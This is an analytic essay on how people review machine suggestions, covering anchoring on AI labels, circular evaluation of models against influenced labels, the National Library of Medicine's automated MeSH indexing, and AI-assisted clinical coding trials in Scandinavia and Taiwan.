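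Langner's study, with two people and a few dozen texts, can't outweigh Schroeder's larger experiment, but both results may be right. Langner's annotators agreed with their model fairly well even without seeing its labels, so showing them the labels could change few of their answers. Without suggestions, Schroeder's workers chose fewer than half of GPT-4's labels. Suggestions can change many answers when people are unsure what the categories mean, but fewer when people would usually have given the same answer. On time, Langner's annotators checked 24 decisions instead of making them, whereas Schroeder's workers had to read and rate an extra list.

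### Accepting a right label or following a wrong one

Workers who agree more with the machine are not necessarily doing worse work. With 20 themes to keep in mind, an unassisted worker may overlook one that plainly applies, and a suggestion can remind them of it. Schroeder and colleagues' experiment had no expert answers to distinguish useful reminders from mistakes. Workers rated the suggestions between somewhat and very helpful, but people who had been misled would probably have given similar ratings.

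To separate the two, researchers need a reference answer and an unassisted group. Then they can measure the effect on wrong labels alone:

Harmful pull = share who accept a wrong label when shown it − share who choose that same wrong label unaided

Suppose the software proposes the unspecified pneumonia code for a record that names the bacterium, and 50 of 100 coders approve it. If 20 of 100 similar coders choose the same code from the record alone, the suggestion accounts for 30 of the 50 errors. The other 20 come from the record or the coders' training, so hiding the suggestion would not prevent them. The same comparison for right labels shows how many correct answers the suggestions add. If suggestions add 30 errors per 100 wrong labels and 10 right answers per 100 right labels, they improve the records overall when the software is right more than three quarters of the time.

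One experiment comes closer to isolating the harmful part, although it concerns hiring. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) describes how researchers simulated an AI's recommendations to control how biased they were. Participants who chose among candidates without recommendations showed little bias. When the recommendations were severely biased, participants' choices followed them around 90% of the time. The unassisted group's choices rule out the explanation that people already held the bias and the recommendations merely matched it. However, choosing candidates is a looser judgement than assigning a code, so suggestions probably influence it more.

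People sometimes rely too little on the machine. In an online fact-checking experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, participants gave the AI's predictions too little weight, largely because they overrated their own information. They also put in less effort when the AI was confident. A person may therefore look less closely at a claim because the AI is confident about it, yet still follow the AI less often than its accuracy would justify. This combination is bad for catching errors, because people would pay least attention to the AI's confident mistakes.

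Wrong suggestions also change the pattern of errors. Language researchers use the term *pre-annotation* for having a machine label data before people do. In 2010 Fort and Sagot studied it in part-of-speech tagging, the marking of words as nouns, verbs and so on. Beck and colleagues cite them for the finding that errors tend to be more systematic when people start from a machine's labels and more random when people label alone. This matters because, as Lyberg noted, systematic errors don't cancel out in published totals.

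### The same mistake from a colleague and from a machine

The studies of clerks did not settle whether people trust a machine more than a colleague. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026, *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*) compared the two using school grades. Each of 1,339 Greek teachers read a student's exercise with five answers. A checklist marked each answer as correct or incorrect, and the work already had a grade of 5 out of 10.

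The grade of 5 was always wrong. Some teachers saw a checklist with four correct answers, so the fair grade was 8 and 5 was too harsh. The rest saw a checklist with one correct answer, so the fair grade was 2 and 5 was too lenient. The researchers also randomly varied whether the 5 came from a human colleague or an AI grading system. The teachers then entered the grade they thought the work deserved.

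Teachers left harsh grades further from the fair grade when the grades were labelled as an AI's rather than a colleague's. The average distance was about 1.6 points with the AI label and 1.4 with the colleague label. After adjusting for teachers' characteristics, Goulas and colleagues estimated the difference at 0.30 points (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50). For lenient grades, the distances were about 1.8 points with the AI label and 1.9 with the colleague label, too close to distinguish.

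The AI label had a small effect compared with the error that remained under either label. A teacher who kept the 5 would have been 3 points off, so on average the teachers removed only about half of the harsh error and less than half of the lenient one. They could have done better without any expertise by counting the ticks on the checklist. Lenient grades stayed further from the fair mark than harsh ones under both labels.

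Goulas and colleagues read the teachers' grades as a sign of strong anchoring on the suggested 5. That is plausible, but no teacher graded the test exercise without a suggested grade. Some may have missed the "fair" grade without any anchoring, because they thought that a wrong answer to an open question deserved partial credit or that two points would discourage a child who had tried. This problem doesn't affect the comparison between the AI and the colleague, because such teachers should be equally common in both groups.

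Teachers were more likely to leave a harsh grade in place when it came from a machine. After grading, they rated the source on its ability, intent, fairness, responsibility and grasp of the reasons for the grade. In a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate factor, perceived ability accounted for about 73% of the difference and perceived responsibility for about 47%. The shares add up to more than 100% because the researchers estimated each path separately and the ratings overlap. The researchers interpret the results to mean that teachers see strictness as a sign of competence, so they defer to a strict machine but are quick to doubt a generous one.

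This explanation has weaker support than the result it explains. The teachers rated the source after choosing a grade, so some may have rated it to match their choice. On average, they also rated the AI's ability below the colleague's in both the harsh and lenient cases, although the gap was smaller when the grade was harsh. It is hard to see how perceived ability could have led teachers to defer more to the AI than to the colleague.

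These teachers generally distrusted AI grading, but harsh AI grades still influenced them. Their average willingness to let AI grade was −1.0 on a scale from −5 to +5. The effect of the label was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees, taught humanities or felt confident with technology, but the confidence intervals for some of these groups overlap with those for their counterparts. The subgroup results are at most a reason not to assume that staff who are comfortable with software will check it better.

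Schroeder and colleagues told one group of workers that the suggested tags came from AI and did not tell another group the source. The two groups accepted the suggestions at similar rates and found them about equally helpful. So the source of a suggestion seems to matter less than its presence, at least when people have no earlier experience with the system. But the teachers' results show that the source can matter for errors in one direction and not the other. A supervisor who seeds errors should therefore plant both kinds, such as codes that are too severe for the patient's illness and codes that are too mild.

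### Scoring a model against labels it influenced

Reviewed labels often serve later as the reference answers for evaluating the software. If reviewers saw the software's suggestions, the evaluation is circular. Schroeder and colleagues showed how large the distortion can be by scoring the same model output against labels from people who had seen that output and labels from people who had not.

They used the F1 score, which rewards a model for assigning the labels in the reference answers and penalizes it for missing some or adding others. For a single label it can be written as:

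F1 = 2 × matches ÷ (labels the model assigned + labels in the reference answers)

If a model gives a theme to 20 quotes and people working without seeing its suggestions also give it to 20, with 9 quotes in common, the score is 18/40, or 0.45. If people who have seen the suggestions also choose 20 quotes, but 16 match the model's, the score rises to 0.80 even though the model's output is the same.

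GPT-4's average score was 0.47 when measured against the unassisted workers' labels and 0.79 against labels from workers who had seen its suggestions. Llama's average rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same comparison. For the theme of trust and relationships with community organizations, GPT-4's score rose from 0.28 to 0.82. Without the unassisted group, a researcher would have concluded that GPT-4 was good at recognizing this theme.

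The circularity is easier to see in jobs with one label per item. A manager who measures the software's accuracy by comparing its suggestions with the finished records is measuring how often reviewers accepted the suggestions. In the earlier office example, the software was wrong on 100 of 1,000 items and reviewers caught half of the errors. If they corrected those 50, the finished records match 950 of the suggestions, and the software appears to be 95% accurate when it is 90% accurate.

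The same records would mislead anyone choosing a replacement program. A new program that labeled all 1,000 items correctly would score 95%, the same as the program that made 100 mistakes, because it would disagree with the 50 wrong labels that reviewers had approved.

Labels from people who saw one model's suggestions may also inflate a different model's score. When Schroeder and colleagues scored Llama's labels against GPT-4's, the result was 0.62, well above either model's score against unassisted people. The two models evidently applied the themes in some of the same ways, which differed from the workers'. Labels influenced by GPT-4 would therefore probably raise Llama's score too, and a comparison of several models on such data would favor those that resemble the one whose suggestions people saw.

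The annotations by Langner and colleagues show how easily, in ordinary research, showing annotators a model's labels can make their agreement with it hard to interpret. After choosing to show the labels, they reported strong alignment between the model and human judgement. On a measure of agreement about which labels applied, the model scored 0.82 with one annotator and 0.80 with the other, while the two annotators scored 0.79 with each other. A good model might produce these scores, but so might two annotators who both leaned toward its suggestions. Labeling a few hundred items blind and keeping them only for testing would avoid the problem, but would take extra time that Langner and colleagues wanted to save.

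### Crowd workers, short sessions and trained staff

Crowd workers are convenient for experiments, but few of them know greenhouse gas accounting, and they have little at stake in any one table. Trained reviewers should do better on the errors that Beck and colleagues' participants found hardest. The death-certificate verifiers, who caught 69% of errors and had an overcorrection rate of about 1.3%, give some idea of how much better. None of the crowd-worker experiments found an overcorrection rate nearly that low.

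Training doesn't remove the influence of a suggestion, though. The Greek teachers had taught for an average of 20 years and still left much of an obvious error in place. Digital Health Insights describes experiments by the psychologist Aranzazu Viñas and colleagues, in which doctors judged how well a treatment worked for patients whom an AI had classified by their sensitivity to it. In one experiment, patients recovered at the same rate with or without the treatment, and the doctors failed to notice that it had no effect. Their results closely resembled those of lay people in an earlier study by the same team. The comparison is rough because the two groups took part in separate studies, but it doesn't support the idea that professional status is enough to prevent this influence.

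Experts can also err in the opposite direction. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, although extra information about the patient did. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight. They also treated the AI's view and their own as independent evidence, though both may rest on the same features of the image. The researchers concluded that it would usually be best to give a case to either the radiologist or the AI, and rarely to a radiologist with AI assistance. Reviewers who underweight a machine's predictions will tend to overcorrect, which crowd workers who know little about the subject have less reason to do.

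The short sessions make these results harder to apply to routine work than the choice of participants does. Beck and colleagues' participants spent about nine minutes on their ten tables, and the median teacher finished the whole survey in just over seven minutes. Schroeder and colleagues' workers took about 35 minutes. An American verifier in the 1970s who checked 425 certificates in an eight-hour shift had a little over a minute for each, about as long as Beck and colleagues' participants spent on each table, but had to keep up that pace all day. Beck and colleagues suspect that having to type corrections would burden people more in a longer task.

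The experiments also contain far more errors than a working system would. More than half of the counted suggestions about emissions were wrong, and so was every grade that the teachers saw. Because the teachers saw no correct grades, their experiment could not measure overcorrection. People who see an error on every other screen are constantly reminded that checking is worthwhile, while a reviewer of good software may approve fifty suggestions before the next mistake. For both reasons, the catch rates in these experiments are more likely to be too high than too low for errors that any attentive person could find, such as a mistyped figure. For errors that take knowledge to recognize, the crowd workers' catch rate of 31% may well be too low for trained staff.

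A better test would have professionals do their usual work with and without machine suggestions, with the suggestions wrong as often as those from the software they use. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Tajali (2026), in *Teacher Biases and AI*, have registered a trial that meets part of this description. It compares teachers who grade without AI, teachers who have access to an untrained AI tool and teachers who receive guidance from a trained one. The earlier grading experiment had no unassisted group.

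## Library cataloging and the indexing of medical articles

While the participants in those experiments spent minutes with machine suggestions, indexers at the US National Library of Medicine worked with one program for twenty years, until it took over most of their job. The library runs MEDLINE, a database of medical articles, and gives each article about a dozen Medical Subject Headings (MeSH). Like the subject headings for library books, these come from a controlled list, which had about 30,000 headings in 2022.

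The program, the Medical Text Indexer (MTI), began in 2002 by offering optional suggestions. From 2011 it filled in the headings for some journals, and people corrected them. Since April 2022 software has indexed every journal, and people check part of its output. The library has long measured how closely the program's headings match the finished records. Comparing these measurements across the arrangements gives some idea of how much of the output reviewers changed, though none of them is a catch rate.

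### Headings already in the record

The library tried pre-filled suggestions before MTI existed. *A MEDLINE Indexing Experiment Using Terms Suggested by MetaMap* (Aronson, Marcetich and Port, 1997) describes a trial with six experienced indexers and 54 articles. A program called MetaMap matched words in each article's title and abstract to a medical thesaurus. The researchers loaded the resulting headings into a field that is normally empty when an indexer starts work.

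MetaMap matched words to headings without accounting for context. The thesaurus listed "dose" as a synonym of gonorrhea, so MetaMap could suggest the heading Gonorrhea for articles about drug doses. For a study of how exercise affects a reflex that slows the heart, it suggested nine headings, including Depression, Menstruation and Multiple Sclerosis. The article's title mentions a depression of the reflex, and its abstract gives times in "ms". The indexer kept five of the nine headings and added eight others.

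The indexers could delete any suggestions they didn't want, but many tried to understand and correct them. Aronson and colleagues write that the job felt like revising a poor novice's work. Some indexers said that deleting and modifying headings used up the time they had saved on typing. One warned of a potential disaster if an indexer was working very quickly or didn't know all of MeSH.

Nobody indexed the same articles without suggestions, so the trial cannot show how many wrong headings stayed in the records. MetaMap's average precision, a score for placing the headings that indexers ended up using near the top of its list, was 74%, when 60% or less was normal. That looks suspiciously high for a program whose users complained of irrelevant headings. Some headings may have counted as successes only because they were already in the record and nobody removed them.

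### A list to pick from

For the next trial, the library put the suggestions in a separate list. The National Library of Medicine's *A MEDLINE Indexing Experiment Using Terms Suggested by MTI* (2002) reports on ten volunteer indexers, whose experience ranged from under two years to more than twenty. Each indexed one journal issue. MTI combined MetaMap's output with headings from similar articles already in the database and offered about 26 headings per article. Indexers clicked on the ones they wanted. After each article, they answered a questionnaire about the top five suggestions they had not used.

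| Headings for 272 articles | All | Main topics only |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested by MTI | 7,216 | MTI did not mark main topics |
| In the finished records | 3,851 | 1,001 |
| In both | 2,099 | 814 |

Only 29% of the suggestions appeared in the finished records. MTI suggested far more headings than the records needed, so the low acceptance rate does not prove that indexers checked the suggestions carefully. Even if every heading in the finished records had come from MTI, the rate would have been only 53%. The library also counted a suggestion as used if it appeared in the finished record, whether or not the indexer had clicked on it. An indexer who never opened the list would therefore seem to have accepted the obvious headings and rejected the rest.

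Indexers added 1,752 headings, 45% of the total, that were not on MTI's list, which is better evidence that they worked independently. The evidence is weaker for main topics, because MTI had listed 81% of them and indexers had to add only 187.

The acceptance rate depends on the length of the list of suggestions. The National Library of Medicine's *The NLM Indexing Initiative* compares the headings that the 2008 and 2012 versions of the Medical Text Indexer (MTI) suggested for an article about the effect of an anesthetic on hamster heart cells. The human indexer gave the article nine headings. The 2008 version suggested 27 and the 2012 version 14, and both lists included the same seven of the indexer's nine. An indexer who made identical decisions both times would have accepted 26% of the first list and 50% of the second. List length can also affect acceptance rates for OCLC's book suggestions,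 which come as a list too.

A rejected heading is not necessarily an error, either. In the 2002 trial, indexers rated 809 of the suggestions they had left out. They called 34% unrelated to the article but 32% closely related. Most of the closely related ones were too general, such as a heading for diabetes on an article about type 2 diabetes. Such a heading is true of the article but would clutter search results, so it doesn't clearly fit as either right or wrong in the first section's table.

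The list also influenced some indexers. In the final questionnaire, their two most common complaints were misleading headings and headings that were too general. One wrote, "I found myself considering terms that I ordinarily wouldn't have indexed."

Four indexers added headings to five articles after the questionnaire showed them a suggestion again. One had not realized that Data Collection was the right heading for surveys, so the reminder probably improved the record. Another had decided against a heading for a gene but later added it, which may or may not have been an improvement. The library noticed these changes only because the indexers filled in the questionnaire twice for the same article, so there may have been others.

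### Why a wrong heading takes longer than a missing one

Around 2010, indexers told MTI's developers that its long lists slowed them down and made them second-guess themselves, according to *The road from manual to automatic semantic indexing of biomedical literature* (Krithara, Mork and colleagues, 2023). The lists had stayed long for years on the mistaken assumption that indexers could easily ignore what they didn't need.

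Timings from three experiments that year support this account. Indexers took longer to remove a wrong heading than to add a missing one, according to the National Library of Medicine's *NLM Medical Text Indexer First Line Indexing (MTIFL) and MTI Review Filtering*. Before deleting a heading, they had to decide whether they had overlooked something in the article. That may require searching the whole article, while one clear passage can be enough to confirm that a heading is right.

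The library paid its contract indexers by the article, so a long search for a topic that might not be there cost them money. This gives people a reason to leave doubtful headings in a pre-filled record. With a separate list of suggestions, an indexer in doubt could leave a heading out by not clicking it.

The library responded by shortening the lists. *NLM Medical Text Indexer* (Demner-Fushman and Mork, 2016) reports that the share of MTI's suggestions that matched the finished record rose from 30% to 60% between 2007 and 2015. The share of finished headings that MTI had suggested also rose, from 52% to 57%, so the shorter lists did not leave out more of the headings that indexers wanted.

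Indexers also used the program more, consulting it for 16% of articles in 2002 and 62% in 2014 (Mork, Aronson and Demner-Fushman, *12 years on*, 2017). The increase doesn't by itself show growing trust. *User-centered Evaluation of the Medical Text Indexing (MTI) System* (Ruiz and Aronson, 2007) found that more than half of the indexers who answered its survey used the suggestions every day, though three quarters lacked confidence in them.

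### The machine indexes first

Under the library's usual procedure, an indexer read the full article and assigned headings, and a senior colleague then revised them. In February 2011, the library began using MTI for the first step for 14 journals. MTI assigned headings based on the title and abstract, and a person then checked them against the full text, adding and deleting headings as necessary. As in 1997, the program's headings stood unless somebody changed them.

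The library had prepared more carefully for this change. The 2010 experiments measured accuracy and time in fields where MTI already did well, such as microbiology and botany. In these experiments, the arrangement worked for journals that needed few extra entries about chemicals and genes. The first indexer had usually made those entries, so with MTI in that role, the work would have fallen to the reviser. The library also gave these journals a shorter, more precise set of headings than the usual suggestion list. By 2016 MTI was the first indexer for 414 journals, covering almost 10% of the year's articles, and the number of journals later passed 500.

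Book cataloging software may not be ready for this arrangement. In Library of Congress tests, the software's subject headings were right at most half the time, roughly MTI's accuracy when it only suggested terms. A medical library can also select journals that cover a narrow range of topics, while a general library has to catalog whatever books arrive.

The published results for first-line indexing include F1 scores, which measure how closely the program's headings match the finished records, but not the number of headings reviewers changed. The National Library of Medicine reports that journals' scores rose by an average of 0.14 when they joined the scheme, and thinks the extra filtering and special indexing rules were the likely cause.

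MTI's score rose more for a separate group of 51 journals, from 0.65 in 2014, before it became their primary indexer, to 0.86 afterward. Its overall score hardly moved, from 0.58 to 0.59. If MTI suggests 12 headings and the finished record also has 12, a score of 0.65 means about 8 match and people have replaced 4. At 0.86, more than 10 match and people have replaced fewer than 2.

Filtering explains some of this. Demner-Fushman and Mork note that these journals needed special filters to remove doubtful headings, but removing headings cannot help a program find ones it missed. Even if every heading MTI supplied had been right, it would have needed to supply at least 76% of the headings in the finished records to score 0.86, and its overall figure was 57%. These journals may already have been much easier for MTI than the average one. Otherwise, the finished records must have changed, because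 reviewers who started from MTI's headings added fewer of their own than indexers had before.

### Two good indexers, two different records

Indexers often disagree about which topics deserve a heading, so a reviewer who adds fewer headings is not necessarily missing errors. The reviewer may be leaving out headings that another indexer would also omit.

Mork and colleagues collected three older studies that compared indexers' choices of headings for the same articles. All used a measure of consistency that works like the Jaccard score for clinical codes. Consistency was 46% in the 1968 study, 48% in 1975 and 55% in 1983. The first study covered only 16 articles and the last 760, so the 1983 figure is probably the most reliable. If two indexers each give an article 14 headings and agree on 10, they have used 18 different headings between them, and their consistency is 10/18, or about 55%.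 If either indexer's record is treated as the reference answer, the other has made eight errors: four wrong headings and four missing ones.

This limits what any comparison with a single human record can show. Consistency of 55% corresponds to an F1 score of about 0.71, so a program that scored 0.71 would match one indexer about as well as another indexer would. Most of its apparent errors might be reasonable choices. Some could still be serious, such as the heading Gonorrhea on an article about drug doses, but each would lower the score no more than a disputed heading would.

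The limit also makes very high scores suspicious. In the 51 journals, the finished records agreed with MTI at a level equivalent to 76% consistency, well above the 55% for two people. Perhaps those journals are so uniform that two people would also agree on 76% of the headings, but no figure has been published for them. It seems more likely that seeing MTI's headings led reviewers to accept them in many close calls. This may do no harm, and could even make searching easier by making the use of headings more consistent. But the score rises whether a reviewer approves a reasonable heading or a wrong one.

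Mork and colleagues present the first-line program's consistency of 54% as close to the human figure of 55%. This comparison makes the program look better than it is, because people completed the first-line records with the program's headings in front of them. Mork and colleagues also defend using ordinary records to evaluate MTI, arguing that indexers were free to use or ignore its suggestions. But Schroeder and colleagues' crowd workers had the same freedom, and the suggestions they saw still changed many of their labels.

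MEDLINE requires *check tags* for basic facts such as the subjects' sex and age and whether they were human. In the 1983 study, two indexers agreed on about 75% of check tags, compared with 48% of ordinary subject headings. Disagreements about check tags are also easier to settle because the article often states the answer, so check tags are a good starting point for an auditor who wants to count clear errors.

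### Less review, more agreement

The library moved from first-line indexing to full automation in two further steps. Under MTI Review, people checked every article but read only its title and abstract. Under MTI Auto, they checked a small sample of articles.

| Arrangement | What people did | F1 score against finished records |
|---|---|---|
| Optional list, 2015 | Read the full text and chose the headings | 0.59 |
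| First-line indexing, 2011–2020 | Corrected MTI's headings using the full text | 0.64 to 0.77 |
| MTI Review, 2017–2022 | Checked every article using only the title and abstract | 0.89 to 0.88 |
| MTI Auto, from late 2019 | Checked a small sample | 0.99 |

The program seemed to do better as people checked less of its work. Part of the rise is real, because the software improved over these years and the library first automated the journals that suited it. But MTI Review used the same algorithm as MTI Auto and served as a trial stage for it, so better software can't explain the jump from 0.88 to 0.99. Krithara and colleagues call the jump a "false boost". When nobody reviews an article, the finished record is the program's output, which matches itself perfectly. If reviewed articles score 0.88 and unreviewed ones score 1, checking about one article in twelve would produce an average of 0.99.

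A score of 0.88 means that reviewers replaced one or two headings in a record of 12. When the library stopped checking every article, the headings that reviewers would have replaced presumably stayed in the records.

Even the score of 0.88 probably overstates how well the program performed. Reviewers working from titles and abstracts had no more information than MTI did, so they could catch its misreadings but not omissions that only the full text would reveal. Mork and colleagues give the example of an article whose abstract mentions only "rats", while the full text specifies male Sprague-Dawley rats. The correct headings are Male; Rats; and Rats, Sprague-Dawley. A reviewer who carefully compares the single heading Rats with the abstract will find nothing wrong.

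Past indexing could also make an error look plausible. Over five years, indexers had given the heading Cryopreservation to 89% of the articles in the journal *Cryobiology*. MTI could therefore suggest it for a new article even if nothing in the title or abstract supported it. A reviewer who sees only the abstract has little basis for deciding whether the article is one of the 11% that don't need the heading. MTI could also drop a heading that a journal had not used in the previous five years. Both rules made sense while people chose the headings, but once reviewers mostly accept what the program enters, it bases later choices on its own earlier ones.

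The program's overall score reached 0.86 in 2022, just before the library automated all its indexing. Its successor, a neural network called MTIX, scored 0.74 in 2024, according to Giustini, Amar-Zifkin and colleagues (2026), in *Automated indexing in MEDLINE and the Medical Text Indexer (MTI), 2000–2025*. The library is unlikely to have adopted a much worse program. More probably, the older score was higher because it included many records that nobody had fully reviewed. If people indexed the comparison articles for MTIX without seeing its headings, its score of 0.74 is about the level of agreement between two human indexers, and is more impressive than the 0.99.

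### What people still check

In January 2021, more than 576,000 articles were waiting for headings, and articles that people indexed in full took an average of 145 days. The library used automation to clear the backlog and cut the wait to less than a day. An imperfect record available now may be more useful to a searcher who needs this month's research than a good one that arrives in five months.

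The library's remaining specialists, called curators, still correct some of the program's output. In 2023 they checked a random sample of 100 articles a day, as well as articles about genes, proteins and chemicals, which the program handled less well. They corrected the affected records, and the developers used their corrections to improve the program. By 2024 people were curating about a third of all articles, but these were chosen largely because they came from high-impact journals or covered difficult or popular subjects, so that share does not measure the program's error rate. A review of 64 publications about MTI by Giustini and colleagues does not report how many errors the curators catch.

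The daily sample should detect common problems well. It covers roughly 2% to 3% of about 1.3 million articles a year, depending on whether curators also work at weekends. It is much less likely to reveal errors in a rarely used heading. In an audit that Giustini and colleagues summarize, Wilson found that MTIX had wrongly given the heading for the apple genus, *Malus*, to 135 of 1,705 records. In those 135, "apple" was part of a name or a figure of speech. A random 3% sample would contain about four of them, among thousands of other articles. Wilson found the pattern by checking one heading across the database, a method that suits a program that repeats its mistakes.

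Giustini and colleagues cite other audits that found poor indexing of pharmacy research and of research on intersex people. According to another study, a standard search filter for human studies may be less reliable for articles indexed between 2019 and 2024. MTIX later proved more accurate than its predecessor at distinguishing human from animal studies. These audits mostly covered areas where librarians already suspected problems, so their results can't be averaged into an error rate for the whole database.

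Auditors also need reference answers that the program has not influenced. In *Automated indexing using NLM's Medical Text Indexer (MTI) compared to human indexing*, Chen, Bullard and Giustini (2023) therefore used records from 2000, before indexers had MTI. They ran 20 articles through a public version of the program and compared its headings with the original ones. MTI gave 26 headings to a review of dangerously high blood pressure that a person had indexed with four. For a nursing article about genetic testing, it gave only four of the human indexer's 13 headings and left out nursing ethics, although the abstract discussed ethical concerns. It also tended to omit check tags for older people and to rank Male above Female.

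With only 20 articles and software from 2011, this pilot is weak evidence of how accurate MTIX is now. Its design is still useful, but records from 2000 can't be used to test how a program handles new topics. To test that, curators would have to index some current articles from the full text before looking at the program's headings. They already index small sets of articles by hand to teach the software new MeSH terms. If two curators independently indexed a random sample by hand, the library could compare the program's disagreements with each curator to the curators' disagreements with each other.

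## Clinical coding and insurance claims

A wrong code on a hospital record can change how much the hospital is paid. In assisted coding, software proposes codes, and a human coder keeps some, deletes others and adds any that are missing. The final codes determine the stay's Diagnosis Related Group, whose *relative weight* scales the payment. A hospital receives about twice as much for a stay with a weight of 1.2 as for one with a weight of 0.6.

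Insurers also use software, including to flag bills they may refuse to pay. A doctor employed by the insurer then signs the refusal. A pending lawsuit concerns whether doctors at the American insurer Cigna did any review before signing.

### Wrong codes and missing codes

A coder can check a wrong code on the screen against the record, but nothing on the screen prompts the coder to look for a code the software left out. To find a missing code, the coder has to read the record as if there were no software, which is the work the software is supposed to save.

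*Application of Clinical Department–Specific AI-Assisted Coding Using Taiwan Diagnosis-Related Groups* (Lu, Liou and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that both proposes wrong codes and misses right ones. The researchers built it for a medical center in Kaohsiung, Taiwan, from about 110,000 discharge summaries. In development, it found 82% of the right codes, but only 55% of the codes it proposed were right. For a stay that needs six codes, those rates mean about nine suggestions, five right and four wrong, plus one missed code. A coder who deletes all four wrong codes but doesn't add the missing one has a catch rate of 100%, even though the record is still incomplete.

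Assessing review in clinical coding therefore requires both the catch rate and the share of omitted codes that the coder adds. The two could differ a great deal, because a coder can check the suggestions thoroughly without looking for missing codes.

### The Easy-ICD trial

In Scandinavia, junior doctors often assign the clinical codes and medical secretaries check them. Swedish authorities found 22% of main diagnoses wrong in hospital cancer care, and Norwegian auditors found up to 40% wrong for lung disease in a selection of records from 2017. Chomutare, Svenning and colleagues cite these figures in *Artificial Intelligence to Improve Clinical Coding Practice in Scandinavia* (2025) as the reason for testing a program called Easy-ICD in a randomized trial.

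Chomutare and colleagues invited more than 100 coders, enrolled 17 and analyzed the work of 15, most of whom had over five years' experience. Each participant coded 20 Swedish discharge summaries from a gastrointestinal department, first ten longer notes averaging 307 words and then ten shorter ones averaging 166. Nine people coded the longer notes alone and the shorter ones with Easy-ICD, a program that listed five to seven codes for each note. The other six did the reverse. According to a preprint of the paper, participants using the program could pick one or more of the listed codes, or none if nothing fitted. A senior Swedish coder set the reference answers.

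| | Without Easy-ICD | With Easy-ICD |
|---|---|---|
| Median time, longer notes | 270 seconds | 122 seconds |
| Median time, shorter notes | 102 seconds | 119 seconds |
| Coded correctly, longer notes | 56 of 90 (62%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |
| Coded correctly, shorter notes | 36 of 60 (60%) | 63 of 90 (70%) |

Chomutare and colleagues estimate that the program saved 123 seconds (95% confidence interval 81 to 164), or 46%, per longer note. It did not significantly change the time for shorter notes. In the preprint, they call the longer notes "complex" based only on word count, but a short note about a rare disease may be harder to code.

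Easy-ICD didn't change accuracy significantly for shorter or longer notes, but the trial was so small that this is only weak evidence that the program had no effect. For longer notes, the confidence interval runs from 11 percentage points worse with Easy-ICD to 20 points better.

The time saving is also less certain than it looks. Nobody coded the longer notes both with and without Easy-ICD, so the trial compares six people who had it with nine others who didn't. The notes were in Swedish, and five of the six people with Easy-ICD were Swedish, while six of the nine without it were Norwegian. The mostly Swedish group was also a little faster on the shorter notes, even though only the other group had Easy-ICD for those.

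A rough calculation separates the two influences. Let *t* be the factor by which Easy-ICD multiplies coding time, and *g* the factor by which the mostly Swedish group differs from the other group. If both factors are the same for long and short notes, the medians give:

g × t = 121.5/270 = 0.45

g ÷ t = 101.5/119 = 0.85

Solving these gives g = 0.62 and t = 0.73. The program would then have saved about 27% of the time, and the mostly Swedish group would have taken 38% less time even without it. The assumption may well be wrong, since a program that summarizes a text as codes could help more when the text is long. But the published confidence interval doesn't account for this problem. It also treats the 150 longer notes as separate observations, although they came from only 15 people.

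The trial's software logged whether participants accepted, modified or ignored each suggestion, but the published results don't separate right suggestions from wrong ones, so they don't show how often coders caught errors. Most of the five to seven codes on any list were presumably wrong, and participants must have passed over many of them without trouble. The more informative cases are the notes for which the right code was missing from the list. The logs could be used to check whether participants often picked a listed code for those notes while people without suggestions found the right one, which would mean the list misled them.

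Omissions were less of a problem in the trial than they would be in a hospital. Easy-ICD covers 415 codes, all for digestive diseases, and the researchers told participants to use other codes only if none of these fitted. A hospital coder would also have to notice a patient's other conditions, such as diabetes, and would be more likely to miss them if they saved time by reading less of the record. The trial can't show whether its participants read less or only spent less time searching for codes.

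In a Taiwanese user study cited by Chomutare and colleagues, coders' median F1 score rose from 0.83 to 0.92 with a program's help, but they saved hardly any time.

### Three months in a Taiwanese hospital

The Kaohsiung hospital put its program into daily use in February 2023. Its screen shows the discharge summary, test results and suggested codes, with separate fields where coders enter the final ones. Lu and colleagues compared the program's codes with the coders' for 2,632 discharges from the first three months. They left out patients who had procedures, so the sample covers only about a sixth of the hospital's discharges.

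| Program's codes compared with the coder's | Discharges | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Main diagnosis missing | 743 | 28% |
| Main diagnosis present, at least one secondary code wrong | 1,308 | 50% |
| All codes the same | 437 | 17% |
| No codes the same | 144 | 5% |

The coders' final codes differed from the program's in 83% of stays, so they were clearly not approving whole lists, although they could still have accepted many individual errors. One would expect frequent changes when software is often wrong, since even a hurried coder soon learns to distrust it.

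The share of stays with no main diagnosis rose from 24% in February to 32% in April, while the share of fully correct lists nearly doubled, from 11% to 20%. A single accuracy figure would not have shown both changes. A missing main diagnosis is easier to notice than other omissions because every stay must have one, but a coder may wrongly fill the gap with a secondary diagnosis from the list.

Lu and colleagues also report that the coders made 50 errors, or 1.9% of cases, and they present the program as a way to reduce human error. The study had no group of coders working without the program, so the figure can't show a reduction. The figure is probably also too low. The researchers had a coder re-examine records where the program and the original coder disagreed. If the errors were found this way, the count leaves out every wrong code that the program proposed and the coder approved, which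 is the kind of error rubber-stamping would produce.

The paper concludes that the program reduces coders' work time, but it gives no timings. There is reason to doubt this conclusion, because the medical indexers took longer to remove a wrong heading than to add a missing one, and this program's lists usually needed changes.

Lu and colleagues also compared the relative weights, which determine payment, for each set of codes. The weights differed significantly in 12 departments, and in 11 of these the program's codes would have brought in less money. In cardiovascular surgery, the average weight was 0.67 with the program's codes and 0.94 with the coders', so accepting the program's codes would have cost the hospital about 29% of the payment for that department's 24 stays. The program had left out the main diagnosis in 12 of them, partly because doctors had mixed test results and earlier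 treatments into the discharge diagnosis.

In 23 other departments, the difference was not significant, and the researchers suggest that doctors there could use the program to see how a patient's stay is likely to be classified. This relies too much on averages. In dermatology, the average weights were 0.42 and 0.41, but the researchers say the program can miss the main diagnosis there. Errors that raise some payments and lower others cancel out in an average, as happened with the Swedish miners and stonecutters in the census totals.

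### When the suggested code pays more

Hospitals have a strong financial reason to find omissions like those in cardiovascular surgery, but much less reason to find a wrong code that raises the payment. Lu and colleagues list deadlines and optimizing the payment group among the pressures on coders, and write that administrators want assisted coding to produce the best operational revenue. Coders can raise payments honestly, for example by adding the code for a real complication that the doctor mentioned only once. But if they search mainly for higher-paying codes, most of the corrections they make will raise the payment.

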